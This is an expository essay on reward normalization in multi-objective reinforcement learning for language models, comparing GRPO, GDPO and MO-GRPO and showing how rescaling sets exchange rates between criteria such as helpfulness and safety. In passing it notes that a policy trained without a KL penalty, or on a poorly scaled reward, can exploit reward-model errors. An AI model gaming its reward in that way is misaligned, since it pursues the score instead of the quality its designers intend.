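# Reward normalization and the exchange rates it sets between criteria in multi-objective training

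## Several rewards, one training signal

Reward normalization means rescaling scores before a machine-learning system trains on them. It matters most in multi-objective training, where a designer trains a language model to do well on several criteria, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity, and scores each one separately. The scores are usually on unrelated scales. One may run from 0 to 1, another from −3 to 3, and a third may have no known limits. Training needs a single number for each output, so designers commonly rescale the scores and add them up.

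Once several scores are added together, a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, and the rescaling determines how large that gain must be. Technical papers nonetheless tend to present the rescaling as a routine step, in a sentence or two. Some people think normalizing only removes arbitrary differences in units. Others see it as a way to treat the criteria fairly, either by giving them all the same range or by giving them all the same variance. Still others think no statistic can supply the rate at which safety should trade against helpfulness, so somebody has to judge it.

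### From sampled outputs to an advantage

The policy is the model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Reinforcement learning samples outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores come from reward heads, each of which rates an output on one criterion. Some heads are learned. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer on top of a language model turns the model's final internal state into one number. Other heads are short programs that compare an answer with the correct one, check a response's layout, or count its tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

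The reward reaches the policy by way of the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training makes an output more or less likely. At each step the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that raises an output's log-probability, and it multiplies that movement by the advantage. A negative advantage therefore pushes the output's probability down. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an established algorithm, a second network predicts how much reward to expect, and the advantage measures the departure from that prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the second network. As Yuan, Diao and colleagues explain in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), it samples several outputs for one prompt and compares them with each other. These outputs form the rollout group, and the advantage of output i is

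Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the output's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

With K reward heads, every output in the group has K rewards, but the algorithm still needs one advantage Aᵢ per output. An output has only one probability under the policy, and a training step cannot both raise and lower it. If an answer scores well on helpfulness and badly on safety, the algorithm needs a way to decide whether to make that answer more or less likely. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) formally describes maximizing each expected reward as a set of coupled problems that, in general, no single policy can solve all at once. The most common workaround is to collapse the rewards into one weighted sum, which the paper proposes replacing with a combination of policies. Computing one update per reward and then adding the updates does not avoid the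 decision, because each update is proportional to its own advantage. Leaving aside the clipping that PPO and GRPO use to limit step size, the sum of the updates equals the update from the summed advantages.

There are two common orders in which to do the summing. Most projects, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, add up the rewards first and then apply the GRPO formula to the total. With a weight wₖ on each reward rₖ, a number by which the designer states that reward's priority, the total for output i is

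Rᵢ = w₁r₁,ᵢ + … + w_K r_K,ᵢ

and a single σ then divides everything. The ratios between the rewards remain as the heads delivered them. The alternative is separate normalization, which Liu and colleagues adopt, as do Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*. Here each reward passes through its own version of the formula before the adding:

Aᵢ = w₁(r₁,ᵢ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + w_K(r_K,ᵢ − μ_K)/σ_K

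MO-GRPO sets all the weights to 1. GDPO rescales the sum again over the whole training batch, which multiplies every reward's contribution by the same factor and so doesn't change their ratios. Normalizing the rewards before summing them gives each its own divisor, whereas normalizing the sum gives them all the same one. Whether separate divisors are an improvement depends partly on how meaningful the original scales were, and for most reward heads they were less meaningful than one might suppose.

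### Where a head's zero and unit come from

Developers usually train a learned head on comparisons. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers then fit scores r to their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that turns a difference in score into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the model's fit to the comparisons unchanged. A safety score of 0 therefore does not mark a neutral response, and a score of 2 on one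 prompt need not be better than a score of 1 on another.

The unit is a subtler matter. Bradley–Terry belongs to a family of models in which annotators perceive the quality of each output with some random error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the family as P(A beats B) = F(r(A) − r(B)), where the curve F encodes the noise, and different assumptions about the noise lead to different training objectives. Suppose that the underlying qualities are v(A) and v(B), and that the noise has a spread τ. Then the logistic version reads

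P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B))/τ))

Doubling all the qualities and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so we can learn only how large a difference in quality is relative to the noise from the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model sets τ = 1, an assumption that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states explicitly when it derives the model as a special case of a more general one. This assumption fixes the unit of reward, so that 73 percent of judgments favour the better output when the difference is one point, 88 percent when it is two, and 95 percent when it is three.

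So the unit of a learned head is not wholly arbitrary, since a one-point gap has the same statistical meaning on a helpfulness head as on a safety head. But that gap reflects how reliably annotators can tell two outputs apart, which is not enough to justify adding the raw scores. If annotators are twice as erratic about safety as about helpfulness, equal underlying differences will produce safety scores only half as far apart. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks that common practice keeps the score and drops the variation in evaluation, so the finished head does not record how noisy its annotators were. A wide gap also need not indicate an important difference. Annotators who can see a word count will almost always agree that a 100-word answer is briefer than a 105-word one, so a brevity head fitted to their choices would score the two far apart, although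 few readers would care about the difference.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the same point within a single criterion. In their example, one response beats a good reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. Their Bradley–Terry scores differ by about 2.3 points, the same gap as between a response that is as good as the reference and one that beats it 91 percent of the time. Yet a person would consider the first two responses almost equally good.

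The arbitrariness is easier to see with rule-based heads, because an author picks the numbers. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues, where a model learns to call external software, a format head gives 0 or 1 and a correctness head gives anything from −3 to 3. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents on a safety and appropriateness score between 0 and 3, plus a format score between 0 and 2, minus a length penalty that is zero up to 400 tokens per turn and then grows by one point for every further 400. It combines these terms without rescaling them, so, perhaps intentionally, 400 surplus tokens in a turn cancel out one point of safety and appropriateness, a third of that scale.

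The reward in *GuardianBench* (2026), a benchmark on physical hazards for robots and similar systems, can rank a response with the wrong verdict above one with the right verdict. A response earns 0.1 if it contains the required headings in order and a valid verdict, and −1 otherwise. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a response that is much too short or too long loses 1. A response of normal length that has the right verdict but lacks a heading therefore scores −1 + 1 = 0, while one with every heading in place and the wrong verdict scores 0.1. The paper describes the design as encouraging structure, correctness and reasonable length simultaneously, but does not discuss how these values rank structure against correctness.

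Sometimes a reward's scale depends on something even less related to the criterion. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting score between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty whose scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the two before normalizing, the certainty term dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. The argument for normalizing is most persuasive in cases like this, where nobody chose to give one term so much more weight.

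### Three ways to rescale

The usual rules all have the form (r − m)/s, where r is the reward, m is an offset and s is a divisor. They differ in how they set m and s.

Z-scoring subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

r′ = (r − μ) / σ

After normalization, each reward has mean 0 and variance 1 over the outputs used to calculate its mean and standard deviation. GRPO normalizes a single reward, while GDPO and MO-GRPO normalize each reward separately.

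Min–max normalization uses the lowest and highest scores observed:

r′ = (r − min) / (max − min)

so that the worst output seen gets 0 and the best gets 1. Only two outputs determine the divisor, whereas every output affects a standard deviation.

Range normalization looks at the scale instead of the sample. If a and b are the lowest and highest scores that the head could ever give, then

r′ = r / (b − a)

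with a and b fixed in advance. (Subtracting a as well would make no difference to any comparison between outputs.) The rule suits rule-based heads, whose limits anybody can read off the code. For learned heads it may be unusable. In *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025), the developers wanted to train on a learned quality score alongside a rule-based reward for closed questions. The learned scores could fall far outside the interval from 0 to 1, and since nobody knew their possible range, the developers could not normalize by it. With the raw scores, training was very unstable and the learned scorer greatly overshadowed the rule-based reward. Squeezing the scores through a sigmoid or a similar curve failed too, and the team finally scored outputs relative to reference answers.

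The statistics for z-scoring and min–max normalization can come from the rollout group, from the whole batch of groups that the algorithm processes in one step, or from a dataset set aside for the purpose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the first two in *Part I*, a study that reproduces common training techniques under uniform conditions. GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation over the outputs for one prompt, while another algorithm, REINFORCE++, takes them over all outputs in the batch. In the study's experiments, with 128 prompts and 8 outputs for each, group statistics are computed from 8 numbers and batch statistics from 1,024. *Part I* recommends a hybrid that subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation.

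The dataset option is the oldest of the three in work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescales its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the task's prompts and the starting model's outputs, to keep the scale consistent across training. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO implementations also z-score rewards, using the mean and standard deviation of a separate calibration dataset. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no checklist items with the continuous output of a reward model to train medical language models. It computes the statistics from the starting model's outputs on a validation set and freezes them before training begins, because means and variances computed during training shift quickly while the policy is still changing fast.

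These options differ in how long a divisor lasts. A divisor computed from a dataset stays fixed for the whole run, one computed from a batch shifts as the policy changes, and one computed from a group is new for every prompt. If all the outputs in a group score the same on some head, that head's standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the head then contributes nothing to that group's advantages.

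### What one point is worth

The trade between criteria follows from the formulas by simple algebra. Take two rewards with weights w₁ and w₂, offsets m₁ and m₂, and divisors s₁ and s₂. The combined score of an output is

A = w₁(r₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(r₂ − m₂)/s₂

Suppose that the output loses one point on reward 1. Its combined score drops by w₁/s₁. To bring the score back, reward 2 has to rise by some amount x such that x · w₂/s₂ = w₁/s₁, which gives

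x = (w₁/s₁) / (w₂/s₂)

This is the exchange rate, the number of points of reward 2 that change the combined signal as much as one point of reward 1. The offsets drop out because they shift every output's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect comparisons between outputs. The divisors affect the rate as much as the weights do, and when the weights are equal, the rate is s₂/s₁.

A divisor is thus a weight under another name. Normalizing with weights wₖ and divisors sₖ produces the same rates as adding the raw rewards with weights wₖ/sₖ. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove the corresponding statement for training. Write Jₖ for the average reward k that the policy earns. If one holds the statistics fixed, the expected update from separately z-scored rewards climbs the objective

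(w₁/σ₁)J₁ + … + (w_K/σ_K)J_K

while adding the rewards before normalizing climbs w₁J₁ + … + w_K J_K. When the statistics come from the rollout group, each σₖ varies from prompt to prompt and so do the exchange rates; a reward that varies little among the answers to a given prompt counts for more on that prompt. The proof idealizes, since in practice the statistics depend on the very outputs they rescale and change as training goes on, but it confirms that the divisor alters what the policy learns to pursue.

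Leaving the rewards unnormalized still sets an exchange rate, because it amounts to setting every sₖ to 1. Wang and colleagues give an example with two Bradley–Terry heads, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The first of two responses beats the reference answer 90 percent of the time on each criterion. The second beats it 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. In points relative to the reference, the first scores 2.2 + 2.2 and the second −0.2 + 4.6, so both have a raw sum of 4.4. Wang and colleagues think the first response should win if the aim is for outputs to be good on both criteria, and they propose a transformation of the rewards that makes it win. Someone else might accept the tie. Either way, the raw sum trades one point of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, even though nobody chose that rate.

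### Why a single reward is different

If the divisor matters this much, it may seem odd that normalization ever passed for a technicality. With one reward it nearly is one. Language-model training commonly maximizes the average reward minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the starting model. Without the penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Let λ be the strength of the penalty and π₀ the starting model. The best attainable policy then has a known form, which Wang and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both use:

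π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Normalization replaces r with (r − m)/s. Subtracting m contributes the same factor to every output, which cancels in the final scaling. The remaining factor, exp(r(y)/(sλ)), gives the same policy as the raw reward with a penalty of sλ. Halving all the rewards, for instance, has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The policy stays closer to the starting model, but the same outputs gain most from training, in the same order, and a designer can undo the change by adjusting λ.

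Scale also affects the speed of training, again by changing the strength of the signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², and they prove that a reward with low variance under the starting policy leads to slow progress, however accurately it ranks outputs. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation makes the signal stronger on some prompts than on others, and Zihe Liu and colleagues warn that it can make updates very large on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This changes the emphasis among prompts, but with only one criterion, there is no trade-off between criteria.

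With two rewards the exponent becomes

(w₁r₁/s₁ + w₂r₂/s₂) / λ

and λ can absorb only a factor common to both terms. Doubling both divisors again weakens the signal as a whole. Doubling one of them changes which outputs training favours, and no setting of λ will reverse that. In general K rewards have K coefficients wₖ/sₖ, which amount to one overall strength and K − 1 exchange rates. The strength is what a designer with a single reward has learned to regard as a tuning matter, and the rates have no counterpart there.

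### The same five responses under three rules

A small example shows how much the rule can matter. A policy answers one prompt five times. One reward head scores the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and another scores them for safety from 0 to 1. Answer R is the most helpful and the least safe. P is nearly as helpful and moderately safe, while Q is the safest but much less helpful. T and U are useless and no safer than P. Both criteria have a weight of 1.

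| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Min–max sum | Z-score sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | **10** | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| P | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | **1.4** | 1.07 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | **1.26** |
| T | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.02 |
| U | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.02 |

The raw sum weights a safety point and a helpfulness point equally. Safety varies by at most one point, so it has little effect on the sum, and R ranks first.

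Min–max normalization divides helpfulness by 10 and safety by 1, so one safety point is now worth 10 helpfulness points. P gets 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and Q gets 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so P ranks first.

For z-scoring, the mean helpfulness is 4.4 and the standard deviation about 4.32, while safety has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.316. P stands 1.07 standard deviations above the mean on helpfulness and exactly at the mean on safety. Q stands 0.32 below the mean on helpfulness and 1.58 above it on safety, for a total of 1.26, and wins. The exchange rate is 4.32/0.316, or about 13.7 helpfulness points for one safety point. (Some software computes standard deviations with n − 1 in place of n. Both divisors then grow by the same factor and the rate stays at 13.7.)

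The rate is higher than under min–max because three of the five safety scores equal the mean, which makes their standard deviation small for a range of 1, whereas the helpfulness scores cluster towards the two ends of their range. The difference is modest, but it reverses the choice between P and Q. Moving from P to Q loses 6 helpfulness points and gains half a safety point, which is worth 5 helpfulness points under min–max and 6.8 under standardization.

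Range normalization gives the same result as min–max here if the helpfulness head can output scores from 0 to 10 and the safety head from 0 to 1. If the helpfulness head could output scores up to 20, though no response scored that high, its divisor would be 20 and a safety point would be worth 20 helpfulness points. Q would then have the higher total, 1.15 to 0.95.

Training nudges the probability of every response according to its advantage, rather than just picking a winner, and the normalization methods differ here too. If the algorithm adds the raw rewards and then normalizes the total, R gets an advantage of 1.22 and Q gets −0.22, so the unsafe response becomes more likely and the safest one less likely. Separate z-scoring reverses the directions, giving R −0.28 and Q 1.26. The responses, their scores and the equal weights are the same in both cases, so "equal weights" does not describe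 a priority unless the divisors are also known. For example, the min–max ranking is the same as the ranking by raw sum with a weight of 10 on safety.

### Finding a rate or setting one

Descriptions of normalization often suggest that it reveals a comparison that differing units had obscured. *MPO* (2025), for example, describes its normalization step as projecting the rewards onto a shared scale on which they can be compared. In robotics, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) instead divides all the reward components by one common number, on the grounds that standardizing each separately would eliminate their relative scale. Preserving that scale makes sense if it carries information, as it does when an engineer has tuned the terms against each other, but much less sense for a certainty score whose size depends on the vocabulary.

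A shared scale does not guarantee comparability, which requires that a difference on one scale can meaningfully count as larger or smaller than a difference on another. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examines this problem for people who rate machine-written text. Even when differences in a person's utilities are meaningful, the zero and unit are arbitrary. Giving all annotators the same 0-to-100 scale therefore does not make their ratings comparable, since one may use only the bottom of the scale and another only the top. Z-scoring does not necessarily solve the problem either. Drawing on work by Craig Boutilier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give a condition that would suffice, together with an assumption about how annotators weigh risks. Everyone must agree on which outcomes are best and worst and assign those outcomes the same two values. Their subject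 is disagreement among people, which Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen had made central to welfare economics, but helpfulness and safety raise a similar difficulty because the most helpful output is seldom the safest.

In the example, a safety point was worth 1, 10 or 13.7 helpfulness points, depending on the rule. If a correct rate existed before anyone chose a rule, at most one of these figures matches it, and a good rule tends to produce that rate. Otherwise, the rule set the rate, and whoever chose the rule decided how much helpfulness the policy should give up for safety.

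## The view that normalizing removes an accident of scale

Engineers who normalize rewards separately usually think they are removing an exchange rate that the raw scores impose and nobody chose, rather than choosing one themselves. A head that scores from −3 to 3 will usually vary more than one that gives 0 or 1, so it has more effect on the sum, whether or not its criterion matters more. The fullest versions of this case are in the MO-GRPO and GDPO papers. In the first, Ichihara and colleagues argue that the reward with the largest variance takes over the training signal. In the second, Liu and colleagues argue that adding the rewards before normalizing them loses information about which criteria an output met.

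### How the most variable reward takes over

Suppose that GRPO adds the rewards first, so that a single σ, the standard deviation of the totals, divides everything. Ichihara and colleagues measure how closely the resulting advantage A follows each reward by the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 1, the advantage rises and falls exactly in step with the reward. Near 0, the reward has almost no bearing on which outputs become more likely. Their Theorem 1 gives the correlation for a very large group:

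Corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, and Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. The result follows because the advantage is the total reward shifted and rescaled, which leaves correlations unchanged, and because a reward's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ.

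Ichihara and colleagues illustrate this by simulating two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the rewards are independent, their total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.10, so the theorem gives them correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the total. The second reward accounts for 96 percent of the advantage's variance and the first for 4 percent. *Two is better than one* describes the effect as a hidden weight that reduces the less variable reward's influence by exactly the ratio of the standard deviations.

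MO-GRPO z-scores each reward before adding, and Theorem 2 gives the new correlation:

Corr(rᵢ, A) = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

where Zᵢ adds up the correlations of reward i with the other rewards, and Y adds up all the Zᵢ. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, because every standardized reward has a variance of 1 and their sum has a variance of K. In the simulated example, both correlations become 0.71.

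Leaving out the division by σ would not have the same effect, because σ is common to all the rewards. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlations are the same without it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) does recommend leaving it out, but to remove the extra weight on questions with almost all answers right or almost all wrong.

The imbalance gets worse when the rewards conflict. Suppose the two rewards in the example have a correlation of −0.5. The formula then gives the summed reward a correlation of 0.98 with the more variable reward and −0.33 with the other, so the outputs that training reinforces tend to be worse than average on the second criterion. With separate normalization, both correlations are 0.5, which protects a criterion whose head happens to output small numbers.

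With more than two rewards, separate normalization does not always produce equal correlations. If two of three heads are duplicates and the third is unrelated to them, Theorem 2 gives correlations of 0.89 for each duplicate and 0.45 for the third. The even contributions that Ichihara and colleagues describe therefore depend on how the designer has divided quality into heads. Splitting helpfulness into two closely related scores would give it more influence, with or without normalization.

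*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives another objection to the shared divisor. When two rewards nearly cancel, their totals hardly vary, and dividing by the tiny σ inflates the remaining differences. For example, if four outputs have totals of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, exactly as it would with a total of 2. Separate normalization avoids this because, although the standardized rewards also nearly cancel, it doesn't then divide their sum by the small spread within that group.

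### Invariance to rescaling

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that the scale on which a head reports its scores makes no difference to MO-GRPO. Replace each reward rᵢ with aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. The mean becomes aᵢμᵢ + bᵢ and the standard deviation becomes aᵢσᵢ, so the standardized reward is

(aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ − aᵢμᵢ − bᵢ) / (aᵢσᵢ) = (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

which is what it was before. Summing the raw rewards lacks this property. Among the five responses discussed earlier, R had a higher raw total than P, but if the safety head had marked out of 10 instead of 1, the same judgments would have put P ahead. In fact any stretch of the safety scale by more than a factor of 2 reverses the order, since R leads by one point on helpfulness and P by half a point on safety. It is hard to defend a training method whose preferences depend on whether somebody marked out of 1 or out of 10, and with learned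 heads, the scale is often unclear in the first place.

But a method that gives the same result under every rescaling also discards any information in the relative scales. Suppose an engineer scores safety out of 10 and brevity out of 1 because she thinks an unsafe answer is ten times as bad as a rambling one. After separate normalization, her scores produce the same advantages as those of a colleague who scored both out of 1 without thinking about it, so her judgment about the relative importance of the two criteria is lost.

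When the statistics come from the rollout group, differences in scale between prompts disappear as well. *ViRA* (2026), which trains visual agents that can zoom into very large images, shows this for GRPO applied to a single total reward. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by any positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, and the squared advantages average 1 in every group where the rewards differ. Suppose twelve answers are all correct, but one incurs a small penalty for an extra zoom. Its advantage is −√11, or about −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives a similar result for secondary rewards that were deliberately kept small. If all the answers in a group agree, the main reward is constant, and the secondary rewards alone can produce advantages with a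 standard deviation of about 1.

When rewards are added before normalizing, small terms have a large influence only if the main reward barely varies within the group. Normalizing each reward separately gives a small penalty a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt where it varies, including prompts where some answers are right and others wrong. An engineer who made the penalty small on purpose would have to add a weight to make it small again.

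In recommendation, the size of a reward can reflect how much evidence supports it. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) discusses a reward equal to the share of human responders who named a suggested item. If one list in a group of suggestion lists hits an item that only 1 of 40 responders named, the group's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives that hit the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case and reports that dividing by the group's standard deviation helped in its experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, so discarding the scale can be worthwhile even when it carries information.

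### Noise and stakes in the bandit test

Ichihara and colleagues first test MO-GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. There are 50 arms, and each arm k has a hidden quality μₖ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking an arm yields three rewards:

r₁ = μₖ + noise with standard deviation 10

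r₂ = μₖ + noise with standard deviation 1, minus 0.1 · r₁

r₃ = μₖ + noise with standard deviation 0.1

The learner samples eight arms at a time and trains for 5,000 steps. Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO did, whether or not GRPO divided by σ. Both versions of GRPO improved r₂ and r₃ slowly or not at all.

All three rewards measure the same underlying quality. An arm's mean is μₖ on the first reward, 0.9μₖ on the second and μₖ on the third, so the same arm is best on all three. The subtraction in r₂ makes it negatively correlated with r₁ across draws, but it doesn't create a trade-off between arms. The ideal policy is to pick the best arm every time, whatever exchange rate the designer chooses.

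The difference is mainly in the noise, which separate normalization is good at reducing. In the raw sum, an arm that is one unit better gains 2.9 points on average, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 9. If the learner picks arms at random and divides each reward by its true standard deviation, the same arm gains about 1.6 points against noise of about 0.7, so the ratio of gain to noise is roughly seven times as high. This is a good reason to normalize when a reward varies a lot because its head is erratic.

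The bandit test does not include cases where a reward's variance reflects how much is at stake. A safety head's scores might vary widely because some outputs are far more dangerous than others, while a style head's scores vary little because the outputs differ only in polish. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation then shrinks the safety differences relative to the stylistic ones, which matters when the safest output is not the most stylish. MO-GRPO's success on the bandit is therefore little evidence that it would make the right trade-off in such cases.

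Ichihara and colleagues study language models trained on conflicting rewards, such as accuracy and readability in translation. They found that normalizing with a mean and standard deviation fixed in advance prevented the policy from exploiting readability about as well as normalizing with statistics computed for each group. They conclude that the important thing is a reasonable scale, which supports the engineers' diagnosis but leaves open what makes a scale reasonable.

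### Different rewards with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues object to summing rewards before normalizing them, even when the rewards have the same range. They imagine two outputs for one prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards, so that each output has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues think totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger signal than 0 and 1, because an output with a total of 2 has met both criteria instead of one.

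Under GDPO, totals of 0 and 1 yield advantages of ∓0.71, and totals of 0 and 2 yield ∓1.41. The final rescaling over the batch preserves both this difference and the exchange rates. It is meant to stop the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Without it, the advantages from four uncorrelated rewards would have a standard deviation of 2. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge when they left it out.

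This part of the argument concerns how strong the signal should be on different prompts, and separate normalization is not the only way to adjust that strength. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the division by σ also distinguishes the two cases, with advantages of ∓0.5 and ∓1. They reject that remedy because it produces only slightly more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO when there are more outputs or more rewards, and because it did not train well in their tool-calling experiment.

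GDPO also loses information when it compares only two outputs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Each reward becomes a vote for one output or the other. This loses nothing if the rewards are pass-or-fail, but on a scale from −3 to 3, a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 6.

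The other part of the argument is about outputs in the same group. In a lay summary of GDPO for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues compare a response that is accurate but verbose with one that is brief but wrong. GRPO can give both the same score, which they say tells the model that the two are equally good. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the point to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that if the competing outputs are held fixed, an output's rewards affect its GRPO advantage only through their total, so any two combinations with the same total give the same advantage.

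The proof is correct, but these ties are not obviously a fault. A designer who adds two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights treats the two successes as equally valuable. At that one-to-one exchange rate, an accurate, verbose answer ties with a brief, wrong one. If she prefers accuracy, she can break the tie by giving it a weight of 1.01. A method that can produce more distinct advantages separates outputs more finely, but it may still rank them in the wrong order.

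Nor does separate normalization always break such ties. Write (1, 0) for an output that earns only the first reward and (0, 1) for one that earns only the second. With equal weights, their advantages before the batch-wise step differ by

1/σ₁ − 1/σ₂

so they tie whenever the two rewards have the same standard deviation. If these are the only two outputs in the group, the standard deviations are bound to be equal, and GDPO gives both outputs an advantage of zero.

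The three-output example that Liu and colleagues give runs into the same problem. The first reward is (1, 1, 0) across the three outputs and the second is (0, 0, 1), so every output has a total of 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. But the second reward is simply 1 minus the first, which makes the two standardized rewards exact opposites:

r₁ → (0.71, 0.71, −1.41)

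r₂ → (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41)

At equal weights they add up to zero for all three outputs. Unequal weights would give a signal, but they would under GRPO too, because the weighted totals would then differ.

GDPO does distinguish between outputs with equal totals when one success is rarer than the other. Suppose four outputs: two are correct but long, one is brief but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. GRPO gives all but the last the same advantage. Separate normalization gives 0.42 to each correct answer and 0.73 to the brief, wrong one, because only one output was brief while two were correct. The distinction GDPO adds therefore favours the wrong answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, give a similar example with continuous rewards for correctness and format, in which GRPO ties two of the outputs and GDPO ranks the less correct one higher. They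 accept separate normalization but propose reducing a criterion's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum.

It is also hard to say what accident of scale normalizing would remove from pass-or-fail rewards. Both heads already run from 0 to 1, and a point on either means one success. They differ only in their success rates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that for a reward with success rate p, dividing by the standard deviation gives a marginal improvement a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). That weight is 2 when half the outputs succeed and about 10 when 99 percent do. A designer who set the exchange rate at one correct answer for one well-formatted answer would end up with a rate that depends on how often the policy currently achieves each.

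### Equal influence and equal importance

The engineers' case is strongest where a head's scale is arbitrary. Even there, it establishes only that each reward should have a comparable influence on the update, not that the criteria are equally important. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this among their limitations. They consider equal coefficients reasonable when the designer values the objectives equally and the main problem is mismatched scales, but they think equal coefficients can cause trouble when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is more reliable than another.

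Two papers on constrained training draw opposite conclusions from the same algebra. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that adding the rewards before normalizing is equivalent to z-scoring each one separately and multiplying its weight wₖ by σₖ/σ. It treats this reweighting as a distortion and normalizes the rewards separately, though it notes that doing so does not exactly preserve the original objective. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid engine, trained on six costs that include fuel, battery wear and exhaust emissions. It treats separate normalization as the distortion, because the effective weights wₖ/σₖ shift as the policy changes, and so it adds the costs first.

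The disagreement is over what a weight should multiply. Rownak and colleagues had already divided each cost by a fixed reference value for the engine, so their weights apply to quantities that an engineer has deliberately put on a common scale. Standardizing those quantities would undo that work. If the scores come from learned heads whose units nobody chose, standardizing loses less, and a weight on standard deviations may be easier to interpret than a weight on points.

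Defenders of separate normalization can reply that the designer is still free to set priorities by adding weights afterwards. The code that Liu and colleagues published for GDPO multiplies each standardized reward by its weight before summing. Ichihara and colleagues suggest the same extension for MO-GRPO but leave the choice of weights to future work. In principle, weights can restore any exchange rate the designer wants, though whether a trained model then follows them is an empirical question. But anyone who relies on this reply admits that removing the accident of scale did not settle how the criteria compare. The designer still has to decide how many standard deviations of brevity are worth one standard deviation of safety, and leaving every weight at 1 sets that number to one.

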